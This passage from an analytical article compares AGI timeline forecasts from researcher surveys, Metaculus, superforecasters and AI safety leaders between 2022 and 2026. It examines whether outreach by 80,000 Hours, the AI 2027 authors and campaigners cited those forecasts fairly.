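He also found evidence that people had reported the HLMI figures far more widely than the FAOL ones, so anyone who learned of the survey secondhand was likely to see the earlier of its two dates. Choosing HLMI is reasonable for a claim about AGI, but a writer who cites "AI researchers" for 2047 without mentioning 2116 leaves out much of their uncertainty.

### What researchers thought about the letters' concerns

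The open letters contain no timeline, but the survey bears on their signatories' concerns and aims. It shows that calling extinction from AI a serious risk was not a fringe opinion among researchers. Five months after the statement on extinction, respondents put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome from HLMI, such as human extinction, at a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

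The respondents were less sympathetic to slowing down. Asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 30% chose "somewhat slower" and only 5% "much slower". Another 27% preferred the current speed, and 38% wanted faster progress. The question was not about a six-month pause, so the answers do not show how many respondents would have signed the March letter, but they do not suggest majority support for it. More than half also thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

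Respondents also gave a median 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years. By these estimates, a campaign that names a year for superintelligence is making a bolder claim than one that names the same year for AGI. Comparing its date with the 2047 forecast for HLMI would make the campaign look closer to the researchers' views than it is.

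### What a campaigner could have quoted

The survey and Metaculus dates moved at different times, so the gap between them depended on when a writer compared them. The table uses the latest survey published by each point in time.

| Time of writing | Researchers, HLMI | Metaculus AGI | Metaculus weak-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2059 | 2040 (19 years earlier) | 2028 (31 years earlier) |
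| Mid-2023 | 2059 | October 2031 (27 years earlier) | January 2026 (33 years earlier) |
| December 2024 | 2047 | November 2031 (15 years earlier) | October 2026 (20 years earlier) |

When campaigning took off in 2023, a writer could give a date for AGI 27 years earlier by citing Metaculus instead of the researchers. That gap shrank to about 15 years once the new survey was published, and to about 11 years when measured against the December 2024 survey, which was still unpublished.

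It is unclear how many campaigners made this choice. PauseAI, which began in 2023, and other campaign groups have often changed their web pages, and nobody seems to have checked the archived copies for the forecasts they cited. It is plausible that campaigns in these years drew on Metaculus while researchers gave much later dates, but there is much better evidence for the researchers' dates than for the campaigns' use of Metaculus.

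The weak-AGI question had the most dramatic date. The Decoder announced in its headline that Metaculus predicted "human-like AI by 2026", though the article explained that a stricter question gave 2031. An appeal that copied the headline would have matched the forecast it cited, but its date would have been nearly six years earlier than that of the stricter Metaculus question and 33 years earlier than the researchers'. In July, the blog of the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, reposted the article. The person who posted it added that he was "still in the 2029 camp" and that an earlier arrival would be great. His comment was a personal aside rather than an AI safety appeal, but the repost shows how such a headline could circulate among readers who cared about these risks.

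Comparing only the medians overstates the disagreement about the near future. The next table compares the December 2024 Metaculus forecast, which combined the predictions of 1,421 people, with the researchers' answers from October 2023. The researchers' 2042 figures are linear interpolations.

| By | Metaculus, AGI | Researchers, HLMI | Researchers, FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 10% | under 10% |
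| 2031 | 50% | about 20% | under 10% |
| 2042 | 75% | about 41% | about 14% |

A campaign that said in 2024 that there was "a real chance" of AGI by 2031 could have cited either Metaculus or the HLMI forecast, since 20% is a real chance for an event this serious. Of the two, only Metaculus supported the claim that AGI was likely by then. A campaign could honestly cite the researchers to argue for urgency, but not to argue that AGI should be expected within the decade.

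Only one dated outreach text from these years can be compared with the forecasts, 80,000 Hours' revised risk profile of March 2023, which kept the phrase "in the next few decades". In the October survey, the estimated chance of HLMI 20 to 30 years ahead was about 43% by 2043 and 53% by 2053, up from 29 to 42% for nearly the same period in the 2022 survey. The Metaculus median for AGI had by then moved to the early 2030s, well before 2043. The profile's wording had changed little, but it had therefore become more cautious relative to both benchmarks.

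A commenter on AI Impacts' announcement of the survey argued that dates for HLMI and FAOL reveal little about when AI could kill everyone, because a system might be able to do that before any machine had mastered every human task. If this is right, a campaigner could name a much earlier year than the researchers without contradicting them. But the campaigner would have to present that year as a date for dangerous AI and argue for it separately, and neither the survey nor the two Metaculus questions covered when dangerous AI would arrive.

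## 2025: the case for AGI by 2030, and forecasts that moved later during the year

In its March 2023 risk profile, 80,000 Hours expected substantial progress in AI "in the next few decades". Two years later, it told readers that AGI might arrive by 2030. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd wrote two articles on the subject, and the organisation announced that it would focus its work on AGI. The median forecast on the Metaculus AGI question was then in 2030 or 2031, but by January 2026 it had moved to November 2033.

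### The review of expert forecasts

Todd (2025), in *When do experts expect AGI to arrive*, compared five groups by the year by which each gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving. The review came out on 21 March 2025, and 80,000 Hours later retitled it *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The table shows the 25% date and weaknesses that 80,000 Hours lists for each group, along with the group's 50% date where there is one.

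| Group | 25% date | 50% date | Weaknesses Todd names |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders, January 2025 | 2026 | – | Selected for optimism, incentive to hype, no forecasting expertise, too optimistic in the past |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | about 2032 | 2047 | No forecasting expertise, inconsistent answers, some already proved wrong |
| Metaculus, January 2025 | 2027 | 2031 | Unusually interested in AI; skill at near-term questions may not carry over |
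| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2047 | 2060 | Know less about AI, some forecasts already proved wrong, predate the boom of 2023; skill may not carry over |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | about 2029 | 2041 | Even more strongly selected for thinking AI important; skill may not carry over |

Four of the five 25% dates fall in 2032 or earlier, but only one of the four medians falls before 2040. The choice of percentile matters most for the researchers. Their 25% date is five years later than Metaculus's, but their median is 16 years later because their forecast is much more spread out. Todd gives the medians for the researchers and Metaculus in his text but not for the superforecasters or Samotsvety, so readers could not make the full comparison from the review alone.

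The 2026 date for company leaders has weaker support. Todd reports that they expected AGI in two to five years, which from January 2025 means 2027 to 2030. The leaders he quotes don't give percentages, so the 25% figure must be his own reading of their remarks.

Most of the numbers in the review match their sources, but some of the summaries are imprecise. Todd writes that every group shortened its estimates in recent years, but he cites only one forecast from the 2022 superforecasters, which cannot show a change. He also writes that most of the researchers' other estimates "declined significantly" between 2022 and 2023, but the dates they gave for the tasks moved earlier by only one year on average. He attributes Metaculus's definition of AGI to Samotsvety, although the group had written its own.

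At least one of Todd's errors favours later dates. For full automation of labour (FAOL), he leaves out the median of 2116 and quotes a 20% chance by 2079, but Adamczewski's calculation of the averaged forecast reaches 20% in 2051. Todd also reports that the median researcher gave AI only a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, which does little to support his case.

According to the caption under the review's graph, the "mean estimate" on Metaculus fell from 50 years to five in four years, but the text gives a median of 2031, about seven years after the December 2024 reading. The five years probably come from a newer reading, since the Metaculus median was 4 April 2030 on 22 February 2025. "Mean" is the wrong word, because that February forecast put a quarter of the probability after April 2038 and 1.7% after 2199. Even with all the probability placed as early as these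 figures allow, the mean is more than seven years away.

### An argument about inputs

*The case for AGI by 2030* (Todd, 2025) relied less on experts than on the causes of AI progress. 80,000 Hours revised the article in October 2026 and retitled it *Will we have AGI by 2030*, keeping the main argument and adding newer results.

According to Todd, developers have improved AI by training larger base models, using reinforcement learning to teach the models to reason, letting them think for longer, and giving them memory and tools so that they can work as agents. The computing power used for training grows about fourfold a year, and better algorithms make it about three times as effective each year, so "effective" computing power grows about twelvefold a year. Five years of that growth, from GPT-4 to 2028, multiplies it by roughly 250,000. Todd's own figure is 300,000, which he says is the same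 increase that separated GPT-2 from GPT-4.

The other half of the argument is about why 2030 matters. AI companies have expanded so quickly partly by taking over chips that would otherwise have gone into products such as mobile phones. AI already uses around half of the most advanced chip production, so soon it can grow only as fast as manufacturers build new factories. Todd thinks this might limit growth in chip output to about 20% a year from 2029. Electricity and skilled researchers could also run short. Unless AI becomes useful enough by about 2030 to pay for its own development or do much of the research, progress slows.

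The result is a forecast with a peak in the next few years and a long tail, much like the one Ethan Perez drew in the 2020 LessWrong thread. Todd's argument is a reasonable case for taking the next few years seriously, but it doesn't establish how likely AGI is in that period. Growing inputs could make AI superhuman at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but still poor at long, ill-defined projects. Todd regards this as the strongest objection.

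Someone who sees only the title *The Case for AGI by 2030* may well take 2030 as the expected date, but the text is more guarded. In a recording of the article, Todd says he definitely doesn't think AGI by then is guaranteed, only that there is a surprisingly good argument for it. In the revised version, he calls a probability below 10% "clearly overconfident" and very roughly gives a 40% chance to a scenario in which AI has transformative effects within the next few years. He gives another 30% to a slower scenario that gets there before 2036, and adds that these numbers can move by 25 points depending on the day. Early arrival is the most likely of his three scenarios, but he still puts it below 50%.

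When a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked what the article was for, Todd answered that it was the first chapter of a guide for new audiences. In his experience, believing that powerful AI might come soon was what was most likely to make people take AI risk seriously. He also said he would rather be open about his thinking than control the message that tightly. His answer shows that a nearer date served the article's purpose, though not that he exaggerated.

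The shorter pieces around the article described AGI by 2030 as possible. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon*, a primer that combines the argument with career advice, has a section headed "Why AGI could be here by 2030". In June 2025, 80,000 Hours sent its newsletter subscribers a piece on the reasons to expect AGI to take longer, in which it acknowledged "a good chance that AGI won't be here by 2030".

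### A strategy based on a plausible date

That spring, 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. It had ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it would now do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI and hold new articles on other subjects to a much higher standard. It would still list other roles on its job board, but more selectively.

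The main reason the organisation gave was timing. It considered AGI by 2030 "plausible", though "far from guaranteed", and this was much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It based this view on growth in the inputs to AI development and the speed of recent progress. It also saw an opportunity to influence AGI before governments and companies had settled on laws and norms.

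Such a decision doesn't require a median of 2030, since a substantial chance of early arrival can be reason enough to prepare. Critics mostly had other concerns. One thought the movement was losing a career service that had welcomed people interested in any serious problem. The same critic argued that if transformative AI was five years away, experienced specialists in nuclear and biological risks were needed more than ever. 80,000 Hours agreed that such work was important but thought it would do more good by directing its next efforts at AI.

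One commenter objected to the post's use as evidence of the Metaculus AGI question, whose criteria include neither long projects nor learning new tasks at human speed. A staff member agreed that the question was a "mediocre proxy" and said the post had cited it mainly to show how far expectations had moved. The internal strategy document had used a different definition, from Google DeepMind researchers, under which AGI performs at least as well as half of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The organisation had left the footnotes explaining this out of the public post to save space.

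The missing definition matters because the DeepMind standard is easier to meet than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and, at least on physical tasks, easier than the Metaculus test. A system could meet it without robotics and without outdoing every human worker, so it should be expected sooner. Readers of the public post, however, saw a claim about AGI next to a forecast for a different test.

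### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI companies fully automate AI research during 2027, after which AI systems design better AI systems and capabilities grow explosively. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, who had given some of the earliest dates in the 2020 LessWrong thread, and Eli Lifland, one of the leaders of Samotsvety, a forecasting group used as a benchmark.

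The story described an outcome that its authors took seriously but that came earlier than their median forecast. According to Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025*, at publication they expected a superhuman coder, roughly an AI that programs better than the best engineers, a year and a half later than in the story. Counting from 2027, this means between mid-2028 and mid-2029. Todd's review reports a forecast from the same project that gave such a coder roughly a 25% chance of arriving in 2027.

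This distinction is easy to miss when the title contains a year. 80,000 Hours made a video about *AI 2027*, and Wiblin declined to give the number of views because it was rising so fast. He thinks the coverage changed the mood around AI, but concedes that some of the hype went slightly beyond what people believed. Todd told a critic that the scenario described one possible course of events in detail and was not an argument for short timelines. In the revised version of his article, he also warns that the scenario isn't an attempt to say what is most likely.

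### Metaculus moves later

In the available readings of the Metaculus AGI question, the median date moved earlier in the first weeks of 2025, then moved to a later date than the one it started from.

| Date of reading | Median | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | November 2031 | 6.9 years |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | 6.5 years |
| 22 February 2025 | April 2030 | 5.1 years |
| By 29 January 2026 | November 2033 | 7.8 years |

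Wiblin describes a delay of about two and a half years in the forecasts between the start of 2025 and January 2026. Measured from February 2025, when Todd was presumably preparing his articles, the delay was more than three and a half years. In January 2026, forecasters expected a longer wait for AGI than they had a year earlier.

Wiblin's explanation starts with the reasoning models that OpenAI introduced in late 2024, which caused much of the excitement in early 2025. Developers train these models by letting them attempt a problem many times and reinforcing the attempts that reach the right answer. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the result. People in the industry had hoped the skill would carry over to messier work. Over the year, the models became much better at mathematics but not at booking a flight or organising an event.

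Much of the improvement had also come from letting models think for longer before answering. Wiblin puts this share at more than two-thirds and recommends the analyses of Toby Ord, a philosopher who has studied the costs of AI progress. There was enough computing power to go from no thinking time to a minute, but the world didn't have enough chips to repeat that increase several times. More reinforcement learning also looked likely to need a lot of computing power. A model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only whether the final answer was right, and Ord estimates that this kind of training could be a millionth as efficient per unit of computation as learning to predict the next word.

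Older doubts also became more persuasive. Models looked impressive in demonstrations but changed most workplaces very little, perhaps because they don't improve over their first few months in a job as a new employee would. Automating programming would not automate the rest of AI research. Improvements also get harder to find as a field advances. *AI 2027* had left this factor out of its first model, and including it moved the forecast's dates back by one to two years.

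This is a plausible account of a change of mood in the AI industry, but it doesn't show why particular Metaculus users changed their forecasts or whether new users joined with later ones. Wiblin says he isn't very confident in the reasoning. AI companies have repeatedly exhausted one way of improving their models and then found another.

Measured progress gave less reason to move forecasts later. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, puts that year's progress on software tasks on or somewhat above the existing trend, and treats this as evidence that fairly fast progress would continue. It also sees no particular reason to expect progress to become qualitatively faster over the next two years. Someone who had expected progress to accelerate could accept both points and still move their forecast later.

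In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, recorded in July, Wiblin calls his January episode possibly the worst-timed thing he has ever published. AI agents had improved sharply while he was finishing it. The public had taken GPT-5 for a failure, but it had matched the trend in capabilities. Part of the new evidence Wiblin now lists is that longer thinking time contributed less than people had believed. One of his main reasons for the later dates had weakened within six months.

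### The survey nobody could cite

AI Impacts had collected responses to its fourth survey three months before Todd's review, but the new date for a 50% chance of HLMI, 2042, was not published until September 2026, so writers in 2025 still had to quote the earlier estimate of 2047.

The delay worked against outreach because a writer who quoted 2047 made researchers sound more sceptical than they had become. Todd noted in the review that researchers would probably give earlier answers in 2025, and told a critic on the forum that he expected the next survey to have shorter timelines again. Researchers had already given the answers that proved him right.

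They would not have changed his case much, since 2042 was still more than a decade after the Metaculus median. The researchers' date had also moved by five years, compared with 13 between the previous two surveys.

### Which experts to believe

Several commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Todd had featured the wrong experts most prominently. His second article opens with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One critic called this a weak opening because such people have every incentive to promise AGI soon, and compared it to relying on tobacco executives to judge the safety of tobacco. Todd replied that the question was what the technology could do, not whether it was harmful, and that it seemed reasonable to ask carmakers how fast cars will be in five years. He added that he didn't defer to the company heads and that his argument didn't depend on them.

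Another critic pointed to surveys with much later dates. He wrote that the median AI researcher put the automation of all jobs in 2116, and the median superforecaster put AGI in 2081. Todd answered that the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2022, before ChatGPT and well before the reasoning models. He said they had also been badly wrong about the growth of computing power used in training, knew little about AI, and had been chosen for their success in forecasting near-term political questions. He considered their forecast "pretty weak evidence". He added that the AI researchers had also given a 25% chance that AI would be able to do every task by 2032, and that in 2023 they had predicted AI would not write simple Python programs until 2025, though it could probably already do so.

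The two sides used different questions from the same tournament, each choosing the one that suited its case. The 2081 date comes from a curve fitted to answers about Nick Bostrom's judgement. Todd's 25% date comes from the question with a list of tests, which had a median answer of 2060. Neither date is wrong, but the difference in wording accounts for two decades of the apparent disagreement.

Todd is right that a forecast from before ChatGPT should count for less, but it is not obvious how much less, or that a corrected forecast would land near 2030. The researchers expected the Python ability later than it came, so at least the direction of their error is clear. The company leaders have erred the other way, and the review lists that among their weaknesses. The article counted the researchers' lack of forecasting skill against them after opening with executives who had no more of it, and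 a reader could fairly object to that. The objection applies less to the review, where Todd names faults in all five groups.

Later in 2025, another writer on the same forum argued that people repeat shockingly early guesses because they are more interesting than late ones. He said he had never heard a principled reason to prefer them to the forecasts of researchers and superforecasters. He also cited a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI experts thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current methods would lead to AGI. That result doesn't show when they expect AGI, since someone could expect a new method within a few years. His point about repetition is a good one, and he quotes the HLMI and FAOL figures together, which many summaries don't do.

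His own forecast is hard to reconcile with it, though. He put the chance of AGI before 2033 at significantly less than 0.1%, while a straight line through the researchers' 2023 figures gives about a 22% chance of HLMI by then. His forecast was further from the researchers' views than the claim that AGI by 2030 is plausible. The critics have a stronger case against anyone who said AGI was *likely* by 2030, since only a small minority of the surveyed researchers put their 50% date that early.

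### Scoring the claims

The table gives the chance of AGI by the start of 2030, the date used in the 80,000 Hours texts, and by the start of 2028, just after the year in which *AI 2027* is set. Figures between published points are linear interpolations.

| Benchmark | By the start of 2028 | By the start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus AGI question, 22 February 2025 | 34% | 48% |
| Metaculus AGI question, December 2024 | 28% | 39% |
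| Samotsvety, January 2023 | – | 31% |
| Researchers, HLMI, October 2023 | 12% | 16% |
| Researchers, FAOL, October 2023 | under 10% | under 10% |
| Superforecasters, October 2022 | under 5% | under 5% |

These texts say only that AGI by 2030 is "plausible" or "could" happen, so they give no probability to compare with the forecasts. They were compatible with the HLMI forecast and quite restrained compared with Metaculus, whose users in February thought AGI by 2030 nearly as likely as not. Only the superforecasters' estimates and the FAOL forecast give grounds for calling the claim bold, and even that criticism is weakened because 80,000 Hours was privately using a definition of AGI that was easier to meet than any of these benchmarks.

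A reader might instead take the title *The case for AGI by 2030* to mean a 50% chance. In February 2025, that reading matched the Metaculus forecast. It was 19 percentage points higher than Samotsvety's forecast and 34 points higher than the researchers' HLMI forecast. By the following January, the Metaculus median had moved to nearly four years later than this reading.

If the forecast in *AI 2027* of roughly 25% for a superhuman coder covers everything up to the end of 2027, it was slightly lower than the 28 to 34% that Metaculus gave AGI by the same date. Yet a superhuman coder should, if anything, be easier to build than Metaculus's AGI, which must also assemble a model car. The forecast was 13 points higher than the researchers' figure for HLMI, though some of that gap must reflect that HLMI is a much harder milestone. *AI 2027* looked extreme because of its story's timetable, which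 was faster than the authors themselves expected.

### What happened to the pages

In January 2026 the review, now called *Shrinking AGI timelines*, still gave Metaculus figures from December 2024. It dated them, so they were not false, but the median had since moved later by two years. Someone had apparently edited the text without updating the figures, since the later version has a sentence about *AI 2027* that is missing from a copy posted in April 2025.

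Todd revised his second article in October 2026, about 19 months after publication. By then he had reason to think he had been too cautious on some points. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models had saturated it by September of that year. He also removed a study of materials scientists that MIT had disowned, and changed the title from one that promised an argument to a question, *Will we have AGI by 2030?*

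80,000 Hours told its audience about the later forecasts in new material. In his January 2026 episode, Wiblin gave the November 2033 date and explained it at length. This gave listeners more than a corrected number on an old page would have, but it was less useful to someone who found the review through a search engine. When the organisation reposted its June newsletter about five months after sending it, it noted at the top that the text did not reflect any evidence from those months.

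## 2026: safety leaders, campaigners and forecasters compared

The two surveys of AI safety workers published in 2021 had no question about when AGI would arrive, so they could not show whether outreach matched what people in the field believed. A survey from February 2026 included such a question. Its respondents were attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders of work on existential risk, and 59 of them let the organisers publish their answers.

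### What the safety leaders expected

The organisers defined AGI as an AI system, or a collection of systems, that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. As in the AI Impacts surveys, a role counts once someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people, even if no one has built them. The definition is close to full automation of labour (FAOL), but leaves out the tenth of roles that are hardest to automate.

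| | 25% chance of AGI | 50% chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 48 | 59 |
| Median | 2030 | 2033 |
| Middle half | 2028 to 2031 | 2031 to 2036 |
| Full range | 2026 to 2040 | 2027 to 2045 |

Even in this group, only 22% of respondents gave at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, while 73% gave at least that chance by 2035.

Several respondents said they gave later dates because the question included physical work. One would have given a date one to three years earlier if it had covered only computer jobs, because they expected robots to be the last obstacle. If that adjustment is typical, the group's median for purely cognitive AGI would be between 2030 and 2032.

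The leaders' medians were close together, and none was later than 2045, whereas about 15% of the researchers who named years in the 2023 survey put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2073 or later. One reader thought the survey of leaders made timelines look more certain than they are. He pointed out that in a January 2026 forecast for superintelligence, Daniel Kokotajlo's 10% and 90% years were 168 years apart. Another reader replied that one person's uncertainty is different from the spread between people's medians. A person can be very unsure and still have a median close to everyone else's, so the leaders' similar medians don't show that each of them was confident.

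Respondents whose 50% date was 2032 or earlier leaned towards putting more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those with later dates leaned towards putting in less. Advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy were among the fields respondents most often chose as most deserving of significantly more resources, while technical safety research came tenth of 14.

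### Objections to the sample

A critic wrote that the organisers had invited people who largely shared one outlook, which in his view accounts for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He described an echo chamber in which organisers select people partly because they agree with a set of ideas, give them memos by the leading proponents of those ideas, poll them, and then report that leaders in the field agree.

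One organiser accepted that the group was selected in this way, and thought this was fair for an event about existential risk. He doubted that the memos had much influence. The organisers had recommended some at first but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and he thought many people had probably completed the survey before reading them or seeing the full agenda. The complaint about the memos was mainly about which risks deserve more resources, so it casts less doubt on the timeline results than on the results about priorities.

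Another critic listed groups with their own views of AI risk, including people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigners for a pause, academic machine learning researchers and people at Anthropic. He was less worried about who was invited than about the label "AI safety leaders", because he would call only a few people in each group leaders, and in a gathering this large their views are averaged with those of many others. An attendee thought about half the groups the critic named were decently represented.

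A third commenter objected that people who think AGI is very far away have less reason to make a career of AI safety, and that those who worry about present-day AI often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend. This probably makes 2033 earlier than the median of everyone who thinks seriously about AI risk. Including more pause campaigners might move the median earlier, if they expect AGI even sooner than the attendees did.

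These objections matter a good deal for using the survey to predict AGI, but less for judging whether organisations tell the public what leading people in their own movement believe, because the attendees are close to the right sample for that.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

Two months later, a panel with very different members gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers given by the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel between 20 April and 11 May. The panel includes AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, with a separate group of superforecasters.

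For this panel, AGI meant a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote instead describes the milestone as AI that beats the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so there is some doubt about the level of performance required.

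The institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year this would happen if it did. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a median year of 2050. Superforecasters gave about the same probability and a median year of 2047.

The condition makes 2050 look earlier than an ordinary median year would. Someone who says "if I ever marry, it will probably be by 35" has not said that they will probably be married at 35, because they may never marry at all. In the same way, the experts' dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying puts it back:

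*Chance by a given year = chance before 2100 × chance by that year if it happens before 2100*

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

A straight line between the last two rows reaches 50% in about 2057. That date is a better comparison for an unconditional median, such as the safety leaders' 2033, but it is approximate because the 80% and the dates are medians from separate questions. If the superforecasters' answers were spread out like the experts', their unconditional date would be in the mid-2050s.

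The other complication is that this question, like the institute's earlier one about "rapid" progress, is about the panel's opinion. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a forum post about the earlier question, argues that even ideal reasoning would give different numbers for the opinion and the event. The 2026 wording is better than the one the post criticises because it at least produces the probability of a definite event. But a majority of the panel might take several years to recognise AGI, or might never accept that a system meets such a strict standard, and both possibilities make the forecast date later.

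The panel had raised its forecasts of AI's impact over the previous nine months. On a ten-level scale of technological impact, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9, experts who answered both times raised their expected level for 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters raised theirs more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

Their short-term forecasts may still have underestimated AI progress. METR, a research group, measures how long the software tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate would take a human. When the survey opened, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours. This is a reason for caution about experts' forecasts of software abilities, but it doesn't show how far to move forecasts of when AI will match top professionals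 in every office job.

### Metaculus during 2026

On the Metaculus AGI question, forecasters reversed the delay of 2025.

| Date of reading | Weak-AGI median | AGI median | Time remaining to AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | – | November 2033 | 7.8 years |
| 26 February | – | April 2033 | 7.1 years |
| 15 March | – | September 2032 | 6.5 years |
| 26 July | August 2028 | October 2032 | 6.2 years |
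| 26 October | September 2027 | November 2030 | 4.0 years |

The February and March values come from saved copies of the question, and the March copy is in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. The last row probably dates from October. One search listing dated the page to July, but the page's medians differ from those of 26 July.

In that last reading, the middle half of the Metaculus AGI forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The median was still seven months later than the February 2025 median of April 2030, but the time left until the median date was about a year shorter. In the first half of 2026, the Metaculus and safety leaders' medians were nearly the same, at 2032 or 2033.

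The weak-AGI forecast's lower quartile was 23 September 2026, which had already passed if the October date is right. Some forecasters may have left old predictions in place, or thought that an existing system met the criteria but no one had demonstrated it yet. In either case, the September 2027 median is not purely a forecast of future progress.

In a third Metaculus question, 357 forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI 28 months after weak AGI. Adding that to the weak-AGI median gives January 2030, ten months *before* the median for the supposedly lesser "general AI system". Medians from different questions don't strictly add up, and different people answered each question, but a likely reason for the odd order is the robotics test in the "general AI system" question. A campaign could quote 2027 or 2030 from the same page on the same day, so it would need to say which event it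 meant.

### What 80,000 Hours told newcomers

In February 2026, the month of the summit survey, 80,000 Hours published a new introduction to the risks of advanced AI, *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*. In it, Qureshi (2026) expects substantial progress "in the coming decade", potentially to the point where machines outperform humans in many or all economically valuable tasks. The organisation's 2022 profile, published three and a half years earlier, had a very similar sentence but gave the time frame as "in the next few decades".

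Qureshi calls it "surprisingly plausible (though far from guaranteed)" that AGI will arrive within ten years, and elsewhere says there is a decent chance it will. By AGI she means systems that can compete with humans on almost all cognitive tasks, or at least on the most economically valuable ones. She notes in a footnote that this definition is narrower than some popular ones. It is also easier to meet than the safety leaders' definition, which covers physical jobs, and the Forecasting Research Institute's, which requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile.

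Her argument doesn't depend on early arrival being likely. She thinks it is worth preparing for rapid change even if the chance is only 10%, and she tells readers that AGI could be several decades away. Even then, she sees reasons to start now, such as the years it takes to build expertise and redesign institutions. Her example is climate change, where about 50 years passed between the first scientific warnings and the Paris Agreement. This is a claim about how long society needs to respond, not about when AGI will come, so it can't be checked against AGI forecasts.

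The text gives no median date for AGI from any survey or platform, so a newcomer learns that informed people disagree about the timing but not by how much. Qureshi published it on 24 February, before either of the year's two new surveys was available. The summit's organisers were still collecting answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute published its results on 2 June. The Metaculus median was available and would have made her case sound stronger.

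By then, 80,000 Hours had added newer Metaculus figures to the text of its review of expert forecasts. They gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, and the article noted that both dates were two years later than they had been a year before. The organisation deserves credit for reporting a change that weakened the case for urgency. But the article's summary table kept the January 2025 figure of 2027 for the 25% date, so anyone who read only the table saw the outdated forecast.

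In his July episode on timelines, Wiblin said the evidence of 2026 had brought his expected date for AGI forward by about a year, which he thought was typical of people who follow the subject closely. The Metaculus median moved by a similar amount, 13 months, between January and July.

The years he named were for fully automated AI research and development, not for AGI. In January he said he would be "pretty shocked" to see this in 2027, could imagine it in 2028 with surprising breakthroughs, and found it plausible by 2029 or 2030. By July he found it imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028. He still saw a very real chance that the transition would take until the mid-2030s. He said nobody knew how many skills an AI needs before it can improve itself without help, or how far training on checkable tasks such as programming improves performance on messier ones.

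Wiblin also said that even if AGI did not arrive until 2036, this would be an incredibly short time to prepare for such a shock. That judgement would still hold if forecasts moved several years later, but the claim that AGI was "plausible in 2028" would not.

### Dates for automated coding

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gave the most precise dates of the year. Its work is partly outreach, since it publishes scenarios and policy proposals for a wide audience as well as forecasts. Its main milestone is the *automated coder*, which exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, reports that Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. *AI Timeline Forecasters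 Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), a news item on the update from AI Productivity, reports that Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Lifland's forecast had moved later and then come back, much as the Metaculus forecast did, leaving him no bolder than a year earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), he recalls that his median for the slightly harder "superhuman coder" was 2030 when the group published *AI 2027*.

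The August update also contains a simple way to estimate the date. *Uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and the model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

*Months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]*

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The doubling time applies to the uplift minus 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so counting from August 2026, uplift would reach the required level in the spring of 2028.

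The answer depends heavily on the present uplift, which is hard to measure. In an internal survey, Anthropic employees' estimates averaged about 4, while a METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR believes is too low. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest believable value. Using that value in the formula, with his other numbers unchanged, moves the date to spring 2030.

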